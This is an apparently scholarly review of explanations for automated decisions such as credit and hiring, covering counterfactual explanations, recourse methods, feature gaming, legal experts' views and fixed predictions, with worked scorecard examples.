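Harding and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical model. A listener has asked why something happened and faces a decision problem, meaning a set of possible actions with a reward for each one that depends on how the world is. The value of an explanation is the difference it makes to the reward he can expect:

Goodness(*m*) = Σ *π*(*a* | *m*) *R*(*a*) − Σ *π*₀(*a*) *R*(*a*)

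Here *m* is the explanation, *a* is an action, and each sum runs over all the actions open to him. The term *π*(*a* | *m*) is the probability that he chooses *a* after hearing *m*, and *π*₀(*a*) is the probability that he chooses it without an explanation. *R*(*a*) is the reward that *a* brings in the actual world.

In their main example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob, whose house nearby is also thatched, asks Alice why the fire happened because he is wondering whether to replace his roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone does, both are necessary, or either is enough. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in such fires and −1 if it does. In fact both causes were necessary, so Alice can truthfully blame the thatch or the drought, and either answer rules out one of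 Bob's four possibilities.

The answers are equally informative, but one is more useful to Bob. Suppose he believes Alice and chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected reward, so that he tends to choose the better option but sometimes doesn't. Without an explanation, the chance that he wrongly keeps his roof is about 38%. If Alice blames the thatch, it falls to 27%, and if she blames the drought, it rises to 42%. The first explanation is therefore worth about 0.11 to him and the second about −0.04, which shows that a true explanation can leave a listener slightly worse off than no explanation. The answers differ in usefulness only because Bob is fallible. If he always chose the better option, he would replace his roof in all three cases.

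Harding and colleagues also model what listeners infer from omissions. In another example, Bob has arrived late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She answers, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, but he can still conclude that the birthday is not the problem, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned it. A loan applicant who hears only about her debt may likewise conclude that her age did not count. Bob's inference is sound because the model assumes that the speaker wants to help. A lender may have other interests, and can therefore mislead an applicant with a true counterfactual.

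### Whether a pleasing story would do

If the quality of an explanation depends on its purpose, a lender might seem entitled to give any explanation that keeps the customer content. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a related objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that because he had set no limits on the relevance relation, anything could explain anything else, given a suitable choice of relation.

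Harding and colleagues reply that the relation is always causal. In their model, "because" is true only when the fact that follows it was a cause of the event, and the listener's purpose only affects which of the true causes to cite. Elanor Taylor likewise requires an explanation to identify something that made a difference to the decision and to suit the context. If a bank cites "employment stability" when its model does not use that feature, an example from Martens and colleagues, the explanation fails even if it satisfies the customer.

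The model also measures the reward in the actual world, where the listener's feelings may matter little. If a soothing explanation leads an applicant to drop a valid complaint, it harms her, just as the answer about the drought harmed Bob.

These replies rule out false explanations, but selective true ones are harder to exclude. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that it would have approved her if she were a man. Its explanation is true and might help someone who only wants to borrow, but it is useless to her if she is deciding whether to sue. The formula can be used to judge an explanation only after someone has specified her decision problem, and if her sole aim were peace of mind, a comforting truth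 would score best. The account is therefore incomplete without law or ethics to determine which purposes a decision maker is obliged to serve.

### Understanding or recourse first

Much of the technical work on counterfactuals assumes that recourse should come first. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh trace the ethical case for this to a 2020 paper by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano. People pursue their goals through plans that take years and depend on one another. To plan well, a person has to know which steps would succeed. An explanation that lists feasible changes tells her this, and so enables her to reverse unfavourable decisions in many different circumstances. On this argument, decision makers should prefer such explanations to others.

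Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the conclusion and argue that understanding should come first:

1. Someone who asks why a decision went against her wants to understand it, and to understand it she must grasp the main things it depended on.
2. A search for feasible changes discards whatever she cannot change, even if the decision depended mainly on that.
3. Advice about what to change makes her responsible for the outcome, which is appropriate only if the system that refused her is fair and reliable.
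4. Thousands of counterfactuals may be true of one decision by a complex model, so whoever selects among them can pick one that suits their own interests.

They conclude that a decision maker should always explain the main reasons. It may add feasible changes, but it should call them recommendations.

An apartment fire illustrates the third premise. The fire spreads quickly because the property developer used flammable materials that broke the safety regulations. When the tenants ask why it spread, the landlord could truthfully reply that it would not have spread that way if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next home, but it conceals who was at fault. The fourth premise describes what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking, named after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis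 until a result looks statistically significant. To guard against it, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register in advance how they will choose counterfactuals and to keep to that method.

One objection is that feasible counterfactuals also give people some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this but think the amount can be trivial, as it is for the tenants who learn about fountains. Another objection is that people want advice they can use. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that a decision maker can provide both advice and understanding. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear, though they still disagree about whether advice alone is ever enough.

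The first premise is the weakest, because it requires some way to tell the main reasons from the minor ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for this and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. They suggest looking for features that matter consistently across many decision subjects, but a feature that rarely matters can still decide one person's case. Even on a simple scorecard, an applicant's main shortcoming may be her employment or her income, depending on whom the lender compares her with. The example of the 65-year-old avoids this difficulty by stipulating that age weighed most.

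The other three premises do not depend on a ranking of reasons. Advice about feasible changes will hide any unchangeable trait that affected a refusal, and the lender still chooses what to disclose. The case against relying on recourse alone is therefore stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for contesting a decision

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual gives someone a basis for demanding that a decision maker revoke its decision. They set a fairly low standard, requiring the information to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but not to prove the case. But the setting is adversarial, because a person who contests a decision suspects a mistake that the firm may prefer her not to find, whereas someone who wants guidance assumes the decision was sound.

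The dispute concerns which counterfactuals she may use. Suppose that an employer's model rejects Kenji, and that the smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. It is also true that the employer would have hired him if he were white, although by the chosen distance measure this is a larger change. One might hold that only the smallest change counts, because it is supposed to identify what the decision hinged on, and because remote changes could reverse almost any decision. Huang and Grote think that Kenji may rely on the larger change too. Their argument runs as follows:

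1. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision.
2. Which of them is smallest depends on a measure of similarity that people can reasonably dispute.
3. If a change in a forbidden feature alone would have reversed the decision, the employer made Kenji's prospects depend on something that has no legitimate connection to his qualifications.
4. He therefore has grounds to contest the decision, whether or not that change was the smallest.

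The second premise is hard to deny, since the nearest counterfactual on the earlier scorecard changed when the spread of a single feature changed, and that spread has nothing to do with what a lender may consider. For remote changes, Huang and Grote require that the feature be inadmissible and that the decision depend on it robustly enough to justify a review, though they do not say how robust that is. They also disagree with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's emphasis on main reasons. Even if race was a minor factor in Kenji's rejection, he can object that it made the difference.

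A minimal counterfactual can still support a challenge if the smallest change happens to involve a forbidden feature, as in Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students, where the search changed black students' race to white. But a search designed for guidance excludes race, sex and age, the features that matter most in a discrimination claim, because nobody can readily change them. Huang and Grote conclude that people cannot expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes.

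Checking forbidden features one at a time is also not enough. Suppose an employer rejects a woman who is not white. The employer would also have rejected her if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed a white man with the same record, so only changing both traits together reveals the problem. With *n* traits that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or three for two traits and 31 for five. If the model does not use race as an input, no counterfactual will include it, even if postcodes act as a substitute.

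The right counterfactual may also leave much to prove. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm's case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness had little bearing on the work. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, his risk would be low if he ate meat or other animal products. The model has learned a reasonable pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the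 pattern does not apply to him.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, want to stop people from exploring counterfactuals live, because they may search until they find what they hoped for. That worry is more serious when a lender searches for a flattering explanation than when a refused applicant looks for evidence against the lender, since a review will test what the applicant finds. The lender could use a registered method for its own explanations while the applicant asks a limited set of questions.

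### How legal experts judged four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether existing explanations would let people exercise their rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest an automated decision. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of around half an hour each.

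The experts played a legal consultant at a bank that refuses a customer credit. The researchers trained the bank's model, a large collection of decision trees, on German credit data, and it classified about 81.5% of cases correctly. Each expert saw three kinds of explanation for each of two customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified. The three kinds always included the global version of SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, along with two of three other kinds.

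| Explanation | What it shows | Experts who judged it | Can the customer use it to contest the decision? | Can she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | How much each feature contributes on average | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | How much each feature contributed to her own result | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | Two versions of her who would have received credit | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
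| LORE | A rule behind the refusal and a rule that would reverse it | 4 | Half said no and half were unsure | Divided |

Between four and nine people judged each method, so one or two different answers could have reversed several of these results. The study is better evidence of how lawyers reason about explanations than of which method they would prefer in general. It also tested the explanations on experts in a hypothetical case, and the experts could only guess what an ordinary customer would make of them.

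The experts' reasoning does follow the division between purposes. One wrote that the DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", since it tells people how to improve their chances, but found that it did not help to assess the risk of discrimination. Others questioned whether a list of changes that would reverse a decision is the right information for judging whether the decision was lawful. The experts gave similar answers whether the model had classified the customer correctly or incorrectly. One explained that they cared about knowing how the model works, whatever the outcome.

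State and colleagues could not say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and many wanted plain text alongside the charts and both global and local information. In two of the interviews, experts argued strongly that the bank should also justify its decision. The explanations described how the features produced the score but not why the bank relied on those features, which a customer would need to know to argue that the bank was wrong to use them.

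## From a change in a feature to an action in the world

The applicant who scored 60 would have received the loan on an income of $60,000, according to the nearest counterfactual. She cannot type a new figure into the lender's records. She has to do something, and the lender will then score whatever results from it. The first assumption that Barocas and colleagues identify is that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to an action in the world. In her case the assumption has four parts:

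1. She knows which action would raise her income.
2. She is able to take that action.
3. It works within a time that is acceptable to her.
4. It leaves the other features in the model as they were.

Sometimes all four hold, as when someone learns that she has too many lines of credit and can cancel a card or pay off a loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that even then she needs a rough idea of what causes what, which the explanation doesn't supply. An explanation that cites her income is harder to act on, because she could ask for a raise, work longer hours or look for another job, and each would affect the rest of her application differently.

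### The new job and the raise

On the lender's scorecard, each $1,000 of income earns two points and each year in the current job earns ten. The applicant has been in her job for one year, loses 30 points for credit utilisation and needs 100 to pass. Suppose she follows the advice and finds a new job that pays $60,000. Her years in the current job drop to zero, so she scores 120 + 0 − 30 = 90, and the lender refuses her again.

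| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $60,000 with nothing else changed, as in the explanation | $60,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Takes a new job at $60,000 and applies at once | $60,000 | 0 | 90 |
| Takes a new job at $65,000 and applies at once | $65,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Takes a new job at $60,000 and applies a year later | $60,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Stays two years and gets a $10,000 raise | $50,000 | 3 | 100 |
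| Stays four years with no raise | $40,000 | 5 | 100 |

If she changes jobs and applies at once, she needs $65,000, which is more than the explanation led her to expect. If she stays in her current job for two years and gets a raise, $50,000 is enough. Barocas and colleagues plot both cases on a graph of income against length of employment. The better-paid job falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary because changing jobs raises her income but cuts her length of employment. The raise falls on the right side, although it increases her income by less than the explanation required. The explanation describes a change in income alone, but both actions also change her length of employment.

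The statement about $60,000 is still true only if everything else stays the same, and a new job breaks that condition. The applicant can meet the condition only if she knows which variables it covers, and nobody has told her that the lender counts years in the job. Barocas and colleagues describe someone in this position who changes career while trying to raise her income and reduce her debt, without knowing that she should not.

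Timing can also make accurate advice useless. Barocas and colleagues imagine a person who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, that work wouldn't help him qualify any sooner than staying in his job would. If he needs credit immediately and can move to a better-paid job at once, income may be the right feature to mention. The right advice therefore depends on how long each change takes, even when the two features and their distance from the boundary stay the same.

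### Ruling out impossible changes

The earliest technical reply deals with the second part of the assumption. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search for a counterfactual to changes that a person could make:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* in *A*(*x*)

Here *x* is the person's features, *a* is a change to them, and +1 is the favourable decision. *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to this person. An immutable feature such as age allows only a change of zero. A conditionally immutable feature can change in only one direction, such as a doctorate, which someone can gain but cannot lose. Whole-number features change in whole-number steps, so a person's credit cards can go from five to three but never to a fractional number.

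Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation over discrete choices. For a linear model, the solver returns either the easiest change that works or a proof that none exists. The search that Wachter and colleagues designed cannot provide this proof, because it may miss a workable change that does exist. If no change works, the person cannot alter the prediction, and any advice about how to get approved would be false.

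Whether a prediction is fixed depends on the limits set in *A*(*x*). Take an applicant on the same scorecard who earns $30,000, has been in her job for a year and uses 30% of her credit, which gives her a score of 40. Over the next year she could earn at most $5,000 more, complete a second year in the job and pay off her cards. That would bring her score to 70 + 20 − 0 = 90, so her prediction is fixed for that year. If income had no limit, nobody on this scorecard would have a fixed prediction, because enough income outweighs everything else. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that an audit does not wrongly classify someone's prediction as fixed. Drastic changes will then show up as high costs.

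Ustun and colleagues tested the method on the records of 30,000 credit card holders, using logistic regression with a penalty that reduces the number of features the model relies on. When the penalty was small, everyone who was refused had some way to get approved. As the penalty grew, some people no longer had one, although the model's error rate barely changed. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording whether the person defaulted recently instead. The lender could make that change before refusing anyone, and it would help people more than any rewording of their refusal letters.

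They also propose sending each person who is refused credit a "flipset", a list of alternative changes with current and required values. One person in the experiment could have got credit by raising her latest card payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having two months with a zero balance instead of one.

None of this helps the applicant who changes jobs. Unless the constraints link income to employment, the solver treats a rise in income as a change she can make by itself and returns $60,000. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a person can follow a flipset and still fail because she has changed a feature it does not show. They suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or building in a margin. For this applicant, the first remedy would add "in your present job" to the sentence about $60,000, and the second would raise the figure to $65,000 to cover the ten points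 she loses by changing jobs.

### Following an action through to its effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address the fourth part of the assumption by searching over actions and calculating each action's effect on all the features. They represent the world as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its causes plus a remainder specific to the individual.

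In their main example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and approves her if the total reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000. A counterfactual search that ignores causes would find that she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

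1. They infer what is particular to her. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance comes from something other than her salary.
2. They set her salary to $85,000.
3. They recalculate her balance as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves her. She needed a raise of $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual. The effects of an action can also work against a person. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team who learn that their rice would yield more at a higher altitude. Higher ground is colder, so moving the paddy might not improve the predicted yield.

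Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual generally gives someone the profile it describes only if the features she changes have no effects on other features. If the causal model is known, the easiest action found by their method never takes more effort than a workable action taken from a counterfactual. They used German credit records to see how large the difference might be. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the counterfactual was to wait six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 such people, following the counterfactual took on average 39% more effort under logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. These figures depend on a formula for effort and on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the data, so they compare the two calculations but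 don't measure how much effort real borrowers would save.

The method also distinguishes features that a person cannot change directly from features that cannot change at all, which Ustun and colleagues treat as the same. A person cannot act directly on her credit score, for example, but the score will change when she pays off debts. A search that marks the score as unchangeable will therefore miss ways of getting approved.

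The method in its original form still can't handle a new job, because it assumes that each action intervenes on a single variable. Karimi and colleagues cite the job change from Barocas and colleagues as an action that sets income and length of employment together, and they leave such cases to later work. To cover this case on the scorecard, the lender would define "change jobs" as an action that sets years in the job to zero and income to the new salary, then search for the lowest salary that works, which is $65,000. To do this for every applicant, the lender would need a list of the things people do, which differs from the list of features in its model.

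### Gaming

Gaming occurs when a person changes a feature without changing what the lender uses it to measure. Suppose an applicant owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. She can halve her credit utilisation by repaying $1,500, or by opening a second card with the same limit and leaving it unused. Either step gains her 15 points, but only the first reduces her debt. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. A lender that recommends lower utilisation expects the applicant to repay debt, but she may open the second card instead. The lender is then disappointed by the result, as the applicant is when she takes the new job.

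Ustun and colleagues point out that advice can also hurt the applicant if it gets her approved without making her better able to repay, because she may then default on the loan.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate if a model rates them as unlikely to have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, because the model relies on symptoms, but she is just as likely to be infected. The method of Karimi and colleagues accounts for causal relations among the features, but it can still recommend cough drops because it aims only to change the model's decision.

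König and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action that is likely to bring about the real outcome:

minimise cost(*a*, *x*) subject to P(*Y* = 1 | do(*a*), *x*) ≥ *γ*

*Y* = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, do(*a*) means the person carries out action *a*, and *γ* is the required probability of success. Only actions on causes of the outcome can help meet this condition, so the search rules out cough drops but keeps vaccination.

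To make sure that people who improve are also accepted, König and colleagues design the predictor to remain accurate after people act. They prove that the chance of acceptance is at least (*γ* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the decision threshold. With *γ* at 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, this minimum is 0.9. If a cautious lender sets the threshold at 0.9, the minimum falls to (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so a person could do everything the lender recommended, become 95% likely to repay, and be guaranteed only a 50% chance of acceptance.

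The researchers compared the three kinds of advice on four simulated or partly simulated populations, because real data don't show what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Wherever gaming was possible and took little effort, counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues produced almost no improvement. In a simulation of hiring programmers, both recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but it still worked when the researchers refitted the model to the same data, whereas the other advice often failed.

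The advantage can be larger once people start to follow the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives an example in which a model combines a patient's general risk score with her answers in a quick examination. Rejected patients learn to give different answers, which makes the answers less informative. When the decision maker updates the model, the new version relies more on the risk score and rejects the same patients again. The paper concludes that, without additional assumptions, only improvement-focused advice is sure to remain valid after such an update.

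Improvement is still a questionable goal for some of the people a cautious lender refuses, because most applicants just below its threshold would have repaid without changing anything. Asking them to improve puts the burden of the lender's caution on them. König and colleagues themselves accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

Decision makers who want to prevent gaming need the same knowledge of actions that applicants need. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, show this with models that detect automated accounts on Twitter. The most accurate of 901 models scored 0.763 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, but account holders could have gamed 60.0% of its tested predictions. A check that used a simplified description of what account holders could change selected a model that seemed impossible to game, but 57.1%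 of its predictions could be gamed. A check that used the full description selected a model that scored 0.727 and had 9.9% of its predictions open to gaming. Using only features that nobody could change prevented gaming but lowered the score to 0.570.

### Where the causal knowledge would come from

Each of these replies helps only to the extent that its description of the world is correct. Ustun and colleagues' method requires knowing which features a person can change and within what limits. Karimi and colleagues' method requires the equations that connect the features, and König and colleagues' method also requires knowing what causes the outcome itself. Karimi and colleagues say their method's main limitation is its reliance on a true causal model, which is rarely known, but they argue that every method for recommending actions makes causal assumptions. Taking advice directly from a counterfactual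 assumes that the features do not affect one another, or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

Some methods require less causal knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. König and colleagues have a version of their method that needs only a diagram of which variables affect which. It predicts the average effect of an action on people who share the applicant's characteristics, apart from those the action could change. But this version assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, which they describe as difficult to test. For example, if people with stable families both stay longer in their jobs and repay more reliably, a lender could mistake long employment for a cause of repayment.

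For the job change, much of the necessary knowledge is easier to get than this debate suggests. The lender knows that a new job resets the count of years in the present job, because it defined the feature that way, and that waiting two years adds two years to the count. It therefore doesn't need a statistical study to avoid misleading the applicant about a move at $60,000. Past records might help to show whether higher earners in general save more. But only the applicant can judge whether she could find a job at $65,000 or persuade her employer to give her a $10,000 raise, and how hard either would be differs from person to person.

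Barocas and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence beyond the training data. One is records that follow earlier applicants over time and show what those who eventually succeeded did. The other is research with people subject to these decisions about how they respond to models and explanations in everyday life. The records would at least describe things that people managed to do, but those who got a raise and then a loan may have differed from those who didn't in ways that no lender recorded.

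### Measuring which features help

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) asked how often a lender's list of principal reasons includes a feature that, if changed, would get the person approved. According to them, lenders commonly draw up the list with SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one applicant and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Both methods measure how much a feature contributed to the prediction, but not whether the person can change it.

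Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score, defined for feature *j* as

*μ*ⱼ(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x* + *a*) = target, for *a* drawn at random from *A*ⱼ(*x*))

*A*ⱼ(*x*) contains every feasible change to feature *j*, along with any effects of that change on other features. The score is the share of those changes that lead to approval. It is 0 if no change to the feature alone would work and 1 if every change would.

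In their small example, the model refuses an applicant aged 24 who has three existing loans and no guarantor. She can reduce her loans, find a guarantor or do both, but she cannot change her age.

| Feature changed | Reachable values | Model's decision | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1 or 0 | Approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Yes | Approve | 1 |
| Age | None | None | 0 |

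A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the number of loans second, and would leave out her age. If every score is zero, either no change to her features would alter the prediction, or she would have to change several of them together.

The score does not measure her own chance of success, because people do not choose among feasible changes at random. It also depends on the range of changes someone declares feasible. In the running scorecard example, the applicant needs an income of at least $60,000. If her income could take any value between $40,000 and $100,000, the score for income would be 40/60, or about 0.67. If the upper limit were $1 million, the score would be 940/960, or about 0.98, although her prospects would be no better.

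Cheon and colleagues used three public datasets in their main study. HELOC has 5,842 applicants for loans secured on their homes, with 43 features after processing. The German credit data has 1,000 applicants and 36 features, and Give Me Some Credit has 120,268 borrowers and 23 features. They trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They converted the features to discrete values, mostly answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether monthly income is at least $5,000, so that they could check every reachable combination. They also specified constraints that they considered indisputable, such as that nobody gets younger and that a person who stays longer at an address ages by the same amount.

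The first result concerns what any list of features could achieve. The table divides the people whom each model refused.

| Dataset | Model | One feature is enough | Several must change together | Prediction is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
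| German credit | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

Every model left some people with no way to get approved. The share of people in this position varied greatly between models, even on the same data, so a lender's choice of model can determine whether an applicant has any recourse.

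Cheon and colleagues then built notices listing the four features with the highest scores under each method. With logistic regression on HELOC, 77.3% of the SHAP notices and 92.7% of the LIME notices listed no feature that would have led to approval if the person had changed it alone. For 59.0% of the refused applicants, no such feature existed, so any method would have failed by this measure. Among the other 41.0%, the SHAP notices listed one for a little over half and the LIME notices for fewer than one in five.

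| Logistic regression on | No single feature could help | SHAP names none that helps | LIME names none that helps | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 25.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% |

The German data gives the clearest evidence against SHAP as a source of advice. About three quarters of the refused applicants could have succeeded with one change, and none of their notices mentioned it. When Cheon and colleagues removed every feature that people cannot change before picking the top four (last column), the notices improved but still failed many applicants, because a feature can be changeable in principle and make no difference to a particular person's result. Notices based on responsiveness scores always named only useful features, but that follows from how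 the method selects them and is not a finding about applicants.

The measure is strict in that it tests each feature separately. Suppose a notice names income and utilisation, and changing both would have secured approval. If neither change is enough alone, the measure counts the notice as naming nothing useful, even though someone who worked on everything in it might still succeed.

### When the feature is right but the advice is incomplete

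Even a responsive feature may be of little use if the applicant doesn't know how far or in which direction to move it. Cheon and colleagues examined this on a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept the continuous features as they were. XGBoost rejected 23,459 people, and for each person the researchers sampled 500 reachable points for every feature that person could change.

SHAP named credit utilisation in 32.3% of the notices, and it was responsive in 10.7% of those. Some people would have been approved only at particular values. One applicant who was using 99% of his available credit would have been approved if he had cut that to 66% or to about 50%, but not to 55%. SHAP named monthly income in 48.1% of the notices, and it was responsive in 20.6% of those. But in 10.7% of cases income would have led to approval only if it fell, whereas people who read "income" in a refusal letter will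 assume that it needs to rise. One person who earned $4,100 a month would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved.

Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME notices included at least one feature that was responsive, kept working beyond some threshold and moved in the direction people would expect. No notice consisted entirely of such features. A lender could avoid some of these problems by stating the required value, as a counterfactual does, or by training a model that rules out such reversals.

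The percentages describe models that researchers trained on public data, and a bank's own model could behave differently. Sorting income into a few bands also removes small changes that might matter to a real lender. Cheon and colleagues regard their results as a best case for applicants, because real people face obstacles beyond the indisputable ones. An applicant who cannot get a guarantor, for example, has fewer options than the study allowed for.

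Some of the constraints may instead be too strict. On the German data, the study treated the size and length of the loan as unchangeable, whereas Ustun and colleagues, using the same data, had let applicants ask for smaller and shorter loans. On HELOC, the study held an external estimate of each applicant's risk constant. If that estimate works like the credit scores that Karimi and colleagues discuss, it would improve as the applicant paid off debts. Both choices could make a prediction look fixed when it isn't. The finding that SHAP and LIME often name unhelpful features is therefore more secure than any estimate of how many people have no recourse.

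### What to do about fixed predictions

Cheon and colleagues propose that a lender withhold the usual explanation from applicants with fixed predictions and notify its developers or regulators. This spares applicants wasted effort, but Regulation B still requires the lender to state its principal reasons. The lender could state them and add that nothing the applicant could change would alter the present model's decision.

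Finding these people is harder when the features are continuous or the effects of an action are uncertain. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon and colleagues draw random outcomes of feasible actions and count how many get the favourable prediction. To conclude that the true share is below *τ*, with a probability of error of at most *α*, they need more than log *α* / log(1 − *τ*) draws. For *τ* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.05, that means 299 draws, all unsuccessful. The test can miss a rare combination that works, so it gives weaker assurance than the proof Ustun and colleagues obtain for linear models. Cheon and colleagues also recommend repeating the test under different assumptions about what people can change, to see whether the conclusion holds.

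They applied the test to the records of 29,400 defendants in New York State, using a model that predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years of release. The test allowed defendants to clear their criminal history and take part in more programmes, but not to change their age or sentence. Of those predicted to reoffend, 17.3% had fixed predictions, which even a clean record would not have changed. The researchers then relaxed one constraint at a time to find the cause. Letting age at release or a recorded history of drug abuse vary made the largest difference, which indicates that the model relied more on those features than on past offences.

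Checking people one by one can still miss a problem that affects future applicants. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) instead searches for regions of the feature space in which everyone has a fixed prediction, or certifies that a region contains none. Before using a model, a lender could run that search and change the features or the threshold if it found such a region.

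## Comparing changes in different features

A lender has to put dollars and years on one scale to decide whether $20,000 more income is a smaller change than four more years in a job. The second assumption Barocas and colleagues identify is that the training data alone can supply that scale. The third is that the lender can choose between changes without considering the rest of the applicant's life.

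### Two lenders and one applicant

Most work on counterfactuals now measures distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation. Suppose a second lender's five applicants earn $45,000, $52,000, $60,000, $68,000 and $90,000. The median income is $60,000, and the gaps from it, in order of size, are $0, $8,000, $8,000, $15,000 and $30,000, so the median absolute deviation is the middle gap, $8,000. The first lender's applicants had the same median income but a median absolute deviation of $20,000, because their incomes were further apart.

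Suppose the second lender uses the same scorecard and pass mark as the first, and the applicant who scored 60 applies to both.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of income | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Spread of employment | 2 years | 2 years |
| Distance of $20,000 more income | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 |
| Distance of four more years in the job | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Nearest counterfactual | An income of $60,000 | Five years in the job |

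Combining the two changes would not shorten the distance at the second lender, where one unit of distance gains her 20 points through employment but only 16 through income and 15 through utilisation. The two lenders would therefore give her different advice, even though they would treat her identically, because their other applicants earn different amounts.

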